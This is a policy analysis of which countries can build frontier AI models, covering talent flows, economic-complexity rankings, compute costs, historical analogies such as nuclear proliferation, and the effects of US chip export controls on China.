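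Many of these people trained in another country. In its *Global AI Talent Tracker*, the think tank MacroPolo traced researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of those it classed as top-tier, 47 percent took their first degree in China and 18 percent in the United States, but 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China. A prediction based on where they took their first degrees would have greatly overestimated China's share of these researchers and underestimated the United States' share.

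The flows can also change quickly. At the peak in 2022, the United States had a net gain of about 325 AI authors and inventors a month, but in 2025 it gained only 26 a month. India had the largest net loss in 2025, about 17 a month, and Canada went from a strong inflow around 2020 to a loss of 7 a month. These flows are small compared with the totals, but the data don't distinguish recent graduates from leaders of major projects. Because the data identify only talent outside China, they are also a poor measure of how many Chinese researchers are returning home.

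### Capabilities that can board a plane

There is good evidence that migrants bring specialisations with them. *Migrant Inventors and the Technological Advantage of Nations* (Bahar, Choudhury and Rapoport, 2020) studied inventors who had moved from countries that specialised in a given technology. A country with twice as many of these inventors was 25 to 50 percent more likely to gain an advantage in patenting that technology. Inventors might move to places where their field is already about to grow, so the study also used older migration patterns to isolate the effect of the inventors.

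Doubling the number of migrant inventors raises a country's chance of gaining the advantage by 25 to 50 percent, but the absolute change can be small. If the chance was 2 percent, it would rise to between 2.5 and 3 percent. This is an average across technologies and ordinary inventors, however, and a few people with rare experience can matter far more, as engineers returning to Taiwan and South Korea did for chips.

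Relatedness density would probably miss the move of a small group of experienced AI researchers to another country. Suppose 300 people with experience training frontier models moved to Canada. They would increase the number of AI authors and inventors there by less than 1 percent, and AI's share of Canadian papers and patents would hardly change. Yet they could form the core of a frontier developer if they had enough compute. Papers and patents that might reveal the new capability would appear a year or more later, if the company published them at all.

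The theory behind density assumes that capabilities are slow to build and hard to import. That is reasonable for a network of suppliers or a regulator that can certify aircraft, but less so for a researcher's knowledge, which moves with the researcher. A forecaster could add the number of researchers arriving from countries that lead in AI as a separate predictor. This would help detect a change already under way, but forecasting such a change five years ahead would require predicting visa rules, salaries and wars.

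Researchers can also change employers without changing countries. Google DeepMind is based in London, so counting patents by inventors' addresses attributes much of its work to Britain, although an American company controls the models. Britain may already have many of the people it would need for a frontier developer of its own. Whether they would leave Google to join one depends on pay and access to compute, which counts of papers and patents don't measure.

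## Which countries build frontier models, and what predicts that better?

None of the five countries with the highest Economic Complexity Index (ECI) scores for 2024 has a frontier developer. Chacua and Hartog give those scores as 1.69 for Japan, 1.58 for Switzerland, 1.57 for Taiwan, 1.56 for South Korea and 1.45 for Singapore. The United States and China, which do have frontier developers, came 14th and 18th in the 2022 rankings, according to Harvard University's *Atlas of Economic Complexity 10.0 brings new data and product space design*. Opportimes' *Singapore tops the 2023 Economic Complexity Index* (2025) reports that they were 15th and 16th in the 2023 edition. The trade-data website OEC, which calculates its own index from finer product categories, ranked the United States 10th and China 21st that year.

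The 2023 edition of the ECI ranks about 145 economies, and the United States and China each come above 129 of the other 143. That gives an AUC of 0.90, far better than any method achieved on new exports in *Product Progression*, but a forecaster who picked the ten most complex economies would have been wrong about all ten. The AUC is high because most of the other 143 are countries like Chad and Nigeria, which nobody expects to build a frontier model.

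The American score is low partly because the country exports a lot of fuel, which lowers the average complexity of its exports. Its three largest exports in 2023 were crude oil, refined oil and gas, worth $315 billion together. China still specialises in many simple goods as well as sophisticated ones.

Other versions of the index each get one of the two countries badly wrong. OEC's ranking based on scientific papers puts the United States first but China below Pakistan. Harvard economists compare a country's complexity with its income, and the university's *Vietnam and China poised to lead global growth in new Growth Lab projections* reports that China is more complex than its income would predict. The United States would do poorly by that comparison because it is among the richest countries but only about 15th in complexity.

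### Who trains models, and how large they are

Counts of models identify the leaders much better, but they describe the present rather than predict the future. By Stanford HAI's broadest count, which includes small models, American organisations had released 1,618 models by the end of 2025, and Chinese organisations 849. Britain had 229, France 141 and Canada 125. The United States and China together account for two-thirds of the world total. The count for the rest of East Asia and the Pacific rose from 39 in 2018 to 330 in 2025, growing slightly faster than the American count.

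Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* is a narrower count, but a country could rise in it for years without getting closer to the frontier. To be included, a model must have taken more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, which can cost as little as a few hundred thousand dollars. Each model is also counted once for every country where its authors work.

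CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. But 40 percent of those countries have only one project, and 80 percent of the projects launched in the first half of 2026 were for infrastructure such as data centres. India, South Korea, Britain and Taiwan are among the few with working programmes for compute, models and data.

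CNAS finds that all the government-backed models trained from scratch are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. The table compares Kimi K3 with a large model from each of five other countries, including one from Mistral, a private French company.

| Country | Model | Parameters | Share of Kimi K3's |
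|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral Large 3 (2025) | 675 billion | 24% |
| South Korea | A.X K1 (2025) | 519 billion | 19% |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 6% |
| Japan | LLM-jp-3 172B (2024) | 172 billion | 6% |
| India | Sarvam 105B (2026) | 105 billion | 4% |

Size is only a rough guide to quality. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has since released smaller models that outperform Falcon 180B. Mistral Large 3 is probably the strongest of the five. It entered the leaderboard based on users' votes in sixth place among open-weight models, which ranked behind the best closed models.

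Training compute gives a better idea of the distance. A common approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. South Korea's A.X K1 uses only 33 billion of its parameters at a time, and CNAS reports that it trained on about 10 trillion tokens. That comes to 2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of what outside estimates give for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The Japanese model also used about a tenth, and Falcon 180B just under a fifth.

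Better training methods have offset much of this difference. If they cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 2.8 each year, A.X K1 would be somewhat better than the original GPT-4, which implies a lag of two to three years. The lag is probably shorter, because this calculation ignores later training that teaches models to reason.

### Why the rankings miss size

The formula for revealed comparative advantage removes exactly the thing that the United States and China have most of. Suppose that a country's exports of everything grow by a factor of $\lambda$, while world totals stay about the same:

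$$\frac{\lambda x_{cp} \,/\, \lambda X_c}{x_p \,/\, X} = \frac{x_{cp} \,/\, X_c}{x_p \,/\, X} = RCA_{cp}$$

Here $X_c$ is the country's total exports, $x_p$ is world exports of the product and $X$ is all world trade. The $\lambda$ cancels, so a country of 5 million people and one of 500 million get the same ECI if they export the same mix of goods. Ignoring size makes sense when judging whether Singapore is good at making instruments, but a frontier developer has to pay for a certain amount of compute whatever the size of its home economy.

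Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. The next table compares that annual rate with approximate 2025 GDP.

| Economy | ECI rank | GDP | $40 billion as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1 (2024) | $4.3 trillion | 0.9% |
| Switzerland | 2 (2024) | $1.0 trillion | 4% |
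| Taiwan | 3 (2024) | $0.9 trillion | 4.5% |
| South Korea | 4 (2024) | $1.9 trillion | 2% |
| Singapore | 5 (2024) | $0.6 trillion | 7% |
| United States | 15 (2023) | $31 trillion | 0.1% |
| China | 16 (2023) | $19 trillion | 0.2% |

Singapore would have to spend about 7 percent of its GDP to match one American company. Of the five complexity leaders, only Japan could do it for less than 1 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to small countries, because a developer can raise money abroad and sell anywhere. But investors would still have to put an enormous amount into a company whose home government could not rescue it.

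Adding economic size back in makes the complexity score (ECI) almost irrelevant. Multiplying each country's 2023 ECI by its GDP puts the United States first and China second, followed by Japan and Germany. GDP alone gives the same top four, with Germany ahead of Japan.

### Two successes fit almost any theory

GDP identifies the United States and China with a perfect AUC. Several other measures do too, including one unrelated to AI.

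| Measure | First two | Third |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | United States, China | Germany |
| Research and development spending | United States, China | Japan |
| Military spending | United States, China | Russia |
| Electricity generation | China, United States | India |
| Gold medals at the 2024 Olympics | United States, China | Japan |

Table tennis medals predict which countries build frontier models because large, rich countries win more of them, not because winning them helps a country train language models. Two successes are too few to separate the real causes from everything else that comes with size. The five measures agree on which countries have already succeeded, but forecasters want to know which country is next, and for that the measures give four different answers.

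A logistic regression of frontier development on GDP has no finite best estimate, because a steeper curve always fits the data better. The fitted model gives the United States and China a probability of nearly 1 and every other country nearly 0, however unsure a sensible person would be about Germany or Japan.

Trying many measures makes it more likely that one will pick out the United States and China by chance. If 30 countries are candidates, a random ranking has a 1 in 435 chance of putting both in the top two places. A researcher who tried 100 independent random rankings would have about a one in five chance of finding at least one that did.

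A rival predictor therefore needs more support than its fit to the two countries that build frontier models today, such as a convincing mechanism or a record of predicting which countries built older technologies with more cases to test.

### Money, compute and power

The simplest alternative to density is a set of thresholds. A forecaster could rule out any country that lacks $40 billion a year for a developer, access to about a million H100-equivalents, or more than a gigawatt of power to run them. Each threshold has a clear mechanism, since nobody can train a frontier model without chips or electricity. Together, the thresholds also exclude most of the world, which density can't do with any confidence.

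Thresholds are much less useful for predicting which of the remaining countries will succeed. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the government-backed AI investment that CNAS could find outside the two leaders, but neither has a frontier developer. The totals combine money that governments have spent with money they have only announced. Abu Dhabi's government cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Those chips are equivalent to very roughly 10,000 H100s, or around 1 percent of the computing capacity Anthropic probably had at the end of 2025.

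Money was less of a barrier in 2023. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute spending that year at $433 million, which companies or governments in dozens of countries could have afforded. Mistral raised about $415 million that December. But by then Amazon and Google had promised Anthropic up to $6 billion, and its compute spending has since grown about ninetyfold. The United States stood out less for having the money to start than for having investors and cloud companies willing to keep multiplying it. A spending threshold set in 2023 would have flagged far too many countries, and one set today would be partly circular, because current spending is partly a result of earlier success.

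China is hard to explain with a rule based on revenue or spending. Its six leading AI companies together earn only about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI, yet China is the only country besides the United States with developers close to the frontier. Staying a few months behind probably takes far less money than leading, and AI revenue is probably a poor measure of what Chinese companies can spend, since some of them belong to large technology groups.

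The thresholds also rise quickly. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. Chips and research staff made up most of that cost, and electricity only 2 to 6 percent. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) uses a range of 2 to 3.5 a year, which over five years would multiply the cost by between 32 and about 525. With a range that wide, even an exact forecast of what a country could spend in 2031 would not show whether it was enough to train a frontier model.

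### Horowitz: what an innovation costs and how much it disrupts

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on its financial intensity and on how much an organisation must change to use it. Financial intensity is high when each unit is expensive and has no civilian use to share the cost. Organisational change is hardest for older organisations that define their job narrowly and spend little on experiments.

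Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a navy to reorganise around aircraft, so very few countries have operated fleets of them. Nuclear weapons are also expensive but require less reorganisation. Suicide bombing costs little, but in Horowitz's account it spread mainly to groups that were young or willing to change how they operated. Existing great powers tend to benefit from innovations that are expensive but require little reorganisation, while newcomers have a chance when an innovation is cheap but requires a lot of it. States that can't adopt an innovation may ally with a state that has, or look for a way to counter the innovation.

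The early history of computer weather forecasting is a useful test because more countries could then afford the computers. Yang (2025), in *The First Compute Arms Race*, recounts how Sweden made the first real-time computer forecasts during military exercises in 1954, a year before the American weather services began issuing them daily. Sweden had built its own computer, which was briefly the fastest in the world, and the eminent meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby had returned from the United States. The cost was small compared with the Swedish military budget.

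Organisation mattered a great deal in this case. Sweden's civilian weather service was sceptical, so Rossby went to the air force. Britain had at least as much expertise in computing, but its weather service had no computer of its own until 1959. It began issuing routine computer forecasts in 1965, when a new director announced them within about a month of arriving, although his staff wanted another 6 to 12 months. Japan had excellent researchers but little money, and almost a dozen of its graduate students left for American universities. An index of exports would not have shown most of these differences.

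Frontier AI differs from those early computers mainly in cost. At $40 billion a year, it is too expensive for a country like Sweden, however good its organisations are. At that cost, Horowitz's theory predicts slow diffusion among rich states, though less slow because civilian customers pay most of the bill. The theory also explains why so many governments work with American suppliers instead of competing with them.

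The organisational half of the theory is harder to use as a forecast. Several leading developers are young, including Anthropic (founded in 2021) and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot (both 2023), which fits the idea that older organisations adapt badly. But Mistral was also founded in 2023, and the much older Google has stayed at the frontier. Horowitz was also explaining which armed forces adopt an innovation, and a country could buy every model it uses and still reorganise its military around AI faster than the country that built them.

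### Ding: who gains from a general-purpose technology

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks how new technologies help countries rise. He argues that for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, wide use across the economy matters more than dominating an important new industry, which is how many historians explain a country's rise. Wide use depends on what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools, training and professional standards that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers.

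Ding's main evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. In the late 19th century, Germany had the strongest chemical industry and some of the best scientists, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers, spread machine-based manufacturing through many industries, and became the leading economy. A century later, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Ding attributes Japan's failure to do so partly to the much wider base of software engineers in the United States.

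Three historical cases can't rule out other explanations, such as the size of the American market. Ding also compares a larger group of countries and finds that those with better software-engineering education tended to adopt computers faster, which supports his theory of adoption.

Skill infrastructure alone would be a poor predictor of which countries will build frontier models. India has millions of software engineers but no frontier developer. China has developers near the frontier even though Ding considers it weak at spreading new technology through its economy. Neither fact counts against his argument, because he is predicting who benefits from AI, not who builds it. If he is right, a government concerned about national power should focus less on which country builds a frontier model next.

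### Lessons from forecasts of nuclear weapons

The closest historical parallel is forecasting which countries would build nuclear weapons. Like frontier AI, these weapons are expensive and strategically important, and few countries have built them. But there are more cases to study than for frontier AI, because ten countries have built nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

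In *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (1984), Stephen Meyer used indicators such as electricity supply, nitric acid production and the availability of nuclear engineers to judge when each country became capable of building a bomb, then separately examined its possible motives for building one. He concluded that capability alone did not lead countries to start a weapons programme.

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, used a cruder threshold, which a country passed if it made steel and had more than 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity. They estimated each country's yearly chance of considering, pursuing or acquiring nuclear weapons. The chance was much higher for countries above the threshold and for those with long-standing military rivals.

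A newer measure, from Smith and Spaniel's *Introducing ν-CLEAR* (2020), resembles the complexity methods. It starts with a table of which nuclear activities each country has carried out, such as running a reactor or enriching uranium. It then estimates each country's proficiency and each activity's difficulty together, much as the ECI and PCI are calculated from one table. But every column concerns nuclear technology, so exports of cars or cameras can't raise a country's score. An AI version could record whether a country has fabricated advanced chips, run a cluster of 100,000 processors or trained a model above a certain size. It would give South Korea and France partial credit, and so use far more information than a count of two successes.

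Forecasts of which countries will build nuclear weapons have been poor when they relied on countries' ability to build them. Japan, Germany, Canada and Sweden could all have built nuclear weapons decades ago, but none has. Pakistan and North Korea built them despite being much poorer. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only about seven had them by the end of that decade.

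Adding motives helps, but less than the early studies suggested. Mark Bell's *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) tested whether the variables that earlier researchers had found important held up in different models and improved predictions for cases the models had not seen, and most did not. Half a century of data and ten countries that built nuclear weapons were not enough to establish which variables matter, so the two countries that have built frontier AI are certainly too few.

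Frontier AI may be easier to forecast than nuclear weapons because AI developers advertise their models, and the profits give companies a reason to try without any decision by the state. Countries hide nuclear programmes, and many gave up the option under treaties or because an ally promised to protect them. But frontier AI is harder to forecast because its requirements keep rising. A 1945 bomb design still works, and the 5,000-megawatt threshold gets easier to pass as economies grow, while a country that reaches the AI frontier has to reach it again the following year at two or three times the cost.

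### Following at a distance

The case for expecting more countries to succeed starts with how fast costs fall behind the frontier. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. That is a fall by a factor of about 2.8 a year. The cost of a training run for a follower that stays $L$ years behind is then roughly

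$$K = \frac{C}{(g\,d)^L}$$

where $C$ is the cost of a frontier training run today, $g$ is how much that cost grows each year and $d$ is how much cheaper a fixed level of performance becomes each year. If $g$ is 2.5 and $d$ is 2.8, each year of lag divides the cost by 7. For an illustrative frontier run of $1 billion, a follower one year behind would pay about $140 million, and one two years behind about $20 million.

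These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments, and the halving time $d$ is uncertain. The researchers estimated it at 5 to 14 months, which puts the cost of a model two years behind the frontier between about $6 million and $50 million. Most governments could afford even the top of that range. It is therefore unsurprising that the number of government-backed models trained from scratch has roughly doubled every year, as CNAS found, while the number of countries at the frontier has not changed.

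Staying a fixed distance behind the frontier costs more than getting there once. In the formula, $K$ rises in proportion to $C$, so a follower that wants to stay one year behind must multiply its spending by 2.5 every year. After four years, the $140 million run would cost about $5.6 billion. A country whose budget grows more slowly than that will fall further behind even if it makes no mistakes. South Korea has shown with A.X K1 that it can train a large model, but its next two or three models will be much better evidence of whether it can keep up.

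Followers can also build on other people's work. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight model trails the closed ones by six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. The gap can look much wider on the hardest tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government assessment in which testers asked models to exploit 41 recent flaws in browser software. The best closed models gained full control in about 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model, did so in none. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would have seen a smaller gap.

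Open-weight models give every country something close to frontier capability within months, but they mostly spread the ability to use AI rather than the ability to build it. Engineers who adapt an open-weight model learn how to adjust and run it, but not how to keep tens of thousands of chips working on one training run or how to choose the training data. They can, however, study the model's design and train their own model on its answers, which probably shortens a follower country's lag behind the frontier.

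Governments that build on foreign open-weight models depend on a few companies continuing to publish their weights. Three-fifths of the foreign models that governments build on are American, and CNAS finds Meta's Llama in 14 of the 25 projects that name their base model. Chinese models were almost absent from these projects before 2025 but now appear in six countries, including Egypt, Singapore and Kazakhstan. Meta led the early open releases, but Chinese companies now lead. They could also decide that their best models are too valuable to release openly.

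Some governments accept a weaker model to avoid that dependence. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch. Although Apertus is well below the frontier, the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents and got better results than with one of Meta's models. More countries are likely to make this choice if they fear losing access to American models, as happened briefly in June 2026. A forecast that counted models two or three years behind the frontier would therefore have many more successes to predict. That would be enough to test whether relatedness improves predictions based on GDP, which is impossible with only two cases.

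## What have export controls done to the spread of chipmaking and AI?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chinese companies almost certainly have less compute as a result. But China has bought far more chipmaking equipment from Europe, Japan and Singapore, and Huawei has taken much of the Chinese market that Nvidia lost. It is unclear how much of this the controls caused, because China's government was paying for a domestic chip industry long before 2022.

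### From selling chips to renting them

The US government first restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 AI chips in August 2022. On 7 October the Commerce Department extended the controls to other advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. According to *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), the October rule required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese plants make certain advanced chips, and it covered some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. The rule could therefore stop TSMC in Taiwan from making such chips for Chinese customers.

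The department tightened the rule a year later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From November 2023, suppliers needed a licence to sell covered products to companies headquartered in China, even for those companies' offices and data centres abroad. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment the same year. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended American control over foreign-made equipment, and the department also restricted high-bandwidth memory.

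In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, with terms that depended on the country, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that the Commerce Department has considered such sales case by case since January 2026, instead of refusing them by default.

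For 18 days in June 2026, Washington also applied export controls to two AI models. A letter of 12 June required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut the models off for everyone. The department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, and neither model needs an export licence now. The directive was too brief to affect which countries can build frontier models. But as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, it cut off businesses and government users in allied countries without warning.

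Throughout this period, Chinese companies could rent restricted chips they weren't allowed to buy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explained in May that this was legal even when the data centre was in the United States. The Commerce Department closed much of this route with a rule that it released on 16 November 2026 and put into force three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will use their chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million across linked data centres, equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H200s, or half as many as SK Telecom's consortium used to train A.X K1.

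Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face restrictions on future shipments. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, though not for American companies' data centres there. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that systems used by online retailers and social media companies are exempt. The new rule repeals most of the unenforced January 2025 rule, including its controls on model weights.

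It is too early to measure the new rule's effect. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since then, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of that business may go ahead once the companies have licences, or it may move to another country.

### What happened to trade

The most detailed evidence on the earlier controls comes from Bonnet and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They studied monthly exports of 32 products, including chips, silicon wafers and chipmaking equipment, from January 2017 to August 2024. The exporters were the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia.

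The controls applied to only some of these products and mainly to sales to China, so the researchers could make two comparisons at once. They compared, for instance, Japan's exports of a controlled machine to China with its exports of the same machine to other countries, and with its exports of uncontrolled products to China. Their preferred model amounts to

$$E[Y_{odpt}] = \exp\left(\beta D_{dpt} + \alpha_{odp} + \alpha_{opt} + \alpha_{odt}\right)$$

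where $Y_{odpt}$ is the value of exports of product $p$ from country $o$ to destination $d$ in month $t$. $D_{dpt}$ is 1 for a controlled product going to China after the control took effect, and 0 otherwise. The three $\alpha$ terms remove lasting features of each trading relationship, changes in an exporter's supply of a product, and changes in trade between two countries that affect all products. The estimated effect of the controls is $100(e^{\beta}-1)$ percent.

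| Exporter | Chips to China | Equipment to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −22% | No clear change |
| Other six together | No clear change | +66% |
| European Union | No clear change | +139% |
| Japan | −16% | +65% |
| Singapore | +37% | +94% |
| Taiwan | −26% | −38% |

The increase in equipment exports was about $11.5 billion compared with the annual average before the controls, and it took about eight months to build up. The falls in American and Japanese chip exports are less certain, because changes that large would appear by chance about once in 15 to 20 tries even if the controls had no effect.

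The American figure is a poor measure of trade in AI chips. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, so most of them never appear in American exports. Many AI chips are also exported inside servers, which are not among the study's 32 products. Taiwan's 26 percent fall is probably a better measure, but it mixes AI chips with ordinary ones. Bonnet and colleagues also calculate that an export tax of about 4 percent would produce the same fall as the American one. That is an average across broad categories, and the equivalent tax is prohibitive for a chip that nobody may sell to China.

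The controls may not have caused all of the rise in equipment exports. China was building many chip plants at the time, and the model can't fully separate the effect of a control from a rise in Chinese demand for the same product. When the researchers allowed for changes in demand for broader groups of products, the estimated increase fell from 66 to about 37 percent. American equipment exports rose by an estimated 19 percent relative to the comparison groups, though the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The controls alone should have reduced American sales, and strong Chinese demand would explain why they didn't fall.

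Chinese companies also had reason to buy machines early, since they expected Japan and the Netherlands to impose controls. Buying early is a response to export controls, but purchases may drop afterward. The customs codes don't show which machines China bought. Many were probably older models that remained legal and are better suited to making mature chips than leading AI processors.

During 2023, China's share of world chip production rose by as much as 18 percentage points. Bonnet and colleagues think this increase plausibly came from plants China had planned years earlier. Yet Chinese exports of the controlled types of chip fell by about 18 percent after the controls, apparently because domestic customers bought the additional output. A forecast based on exports would have shown a setback for Chinese chipmaking while production was growing.

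The data end before the December 2024 memory controls, which the study seems to misdate to November 2023. It also measures trade and total production, so it can't show how close China has come to making the most advanced chips.

### How far China's chipmaking has come

China can make useful AI chips, but they are several years behind the best and in short supply. SMIC, the main manufacturer, makes Huawei's Ascend 910C with a 7-nanometre process. TSMC introduced processes of that class in 2018 and now has 2-nanometre ones. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) cites estimates that the 910C has 60 to 70 percent of the performance of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, when running language models. On one measure of low-precision arithmetic, it is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's newer B300. These are rough figures from a trade site.

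Some of Huawei's chips depend on foreign manufacturing. IFP, a Washington think tank that supports the controls, reports that TSMC produced more than three million advanced dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, for Chinese companies' AI work, sometimes in violation of American rules. Huawei's 910C chip contains two dies, so that would be enough for about 1.5 million 910Cs. Huawei also stockpiled dies and high-bandwidth memory before restrictions took effect. As with assembly plants in Malaysia, the number of finished chips can greatly overstate how many a country could make on its own.

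Lithography is probably the hardest part of chipmaking to replace. China can't buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so SMIC has to print fine patterns by exposing the silicon several times with older equipment, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine that produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that, and making chips in volume would take longer.

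Memory may limit production sooner. Epoch AI's low forecast for Huawei's output assumes that the company can't get foreign high-bandwidth memory. Huawei is developing its own, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The announced design doesn't show that Huawei can make this memory in large quantities, but if it can, the forecast will prove much too low.

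Huawei plans to start selling its next AI chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the version for training models will arrive three quarters earlier than planned. At the event where it announced this schedule, Huawei also admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. This admission is more informative than most company statements because Huawei has little to gain from it.

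Its claims about sales need more caution. Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). This may well be true, but American law keeps Nvidia's best chips out of China, so higher sales don't show that buyers prefer Huawei's. Growth rates can also make a small industry look large. Revenue at Biren, another Chinese chip designer, rose by nearly 2,000 percent in the first half of 2026, to $183.9 million, which would cover less than two days of Anthropic's compute spending at its current rate.

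### Why China's models are closer than its chips

Chinese models trail the frontier by months, while Chinese chips trail it by years. The gap between models varies by task. In British and American government tests, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in an attack on a simulated company network, while the leading American models reached step 28.5, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Kimi K3 also scored 32 percent at exploiting flaws in browser software, compared with 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model.

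One reason for the difference is that Chinese developers have not had to rely on Chinese chips. DeepSeek trained its best-known models on American chips that it could buy legally because, in IFP's view, the US government was slow to restrict them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still served most of its users with Western hardware.

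Smuggled and rented chips also make it difficult to judge what the controls have done. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that these chips probably provide almost half of China's AI compute. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be roughly a million H100s, which is above Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips but within its range.

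If these estimates are roughly right, the small gap between models is weak evidence that compute controls don't work, because Chinese developers kept up partly by using compute that the rules were meant to deny them. The small gap is also weak evidence that stricter controls would have widened it by much, because developers with fewer chips might have found more efficient methods or concentrated their chips in fewer companies.

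### Delay or substitution?

Supporters of the controls point mainly to China's small share of the AI compute sold since 2022. Huawei can't meet demand for its chips, and DeepSeek lost time by using them. Chinese companies have also gone to great trouble to rent or smuggle Nvidia chips, which they would have little reason to do if they had enough good ones at home.

Critics put more weight on what Chinese companies have learned to do. The controls gave Chinese AI developers a reason to buy from Huawei even when its chips were worse, and those sales pay for better designs and give its engineers experience. Bonnet and colleagues cite research finding that Chinese companies that had relied on American imports innovated more after the controls hit them, while their American suppliers innovated less. They also cite Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2026), who found that affected American suppliers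 lost profits, market value and staff.

Some of the critics have a financial interest. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, for example, is a think tank that receives money from technology companies. Its report *Decoupling Risks* estimates that American chip companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year if they could sell nothing to China, and that their research spending would fall by about $14 billion, or a quarter. But the actual controls are far narrower. The report puts the loss at about $8 billion if the United States blocks sales only to companies on its restricted list.

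ITIF's model is also poor evidence that controls would speed up Chinese chipmaking. Chinese companies gain only $9 billion of the $77 billion, while South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies gain most of the rest. The model gets this result by dividing the lost sales in proportion to each country's existing market share, so it leaves out the learning and government support that critics worry about. It also assumes that American companies could not sell the chips to anyone else. That seems wrong for AI chips, at least while memory and packaging are scarce, because Nvidia can usually sell the processors it can't sell in China to other buyers.

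Export controls can delay a country's access to compute while speeding up its replacement of imports with domestic production. Suppose that, without controls, a country would import 100 units of compute a year and make 5 itself, with its own output growing by 30 percent a year. Controls cut its imports to 30 units a year but raise the growth of its own output to 60 percent. The country then gets less compute each year than it would have without controls for the first six years, and more from the seventh. If controls raise growth to only 40 percent, it gets less until the tenth year.

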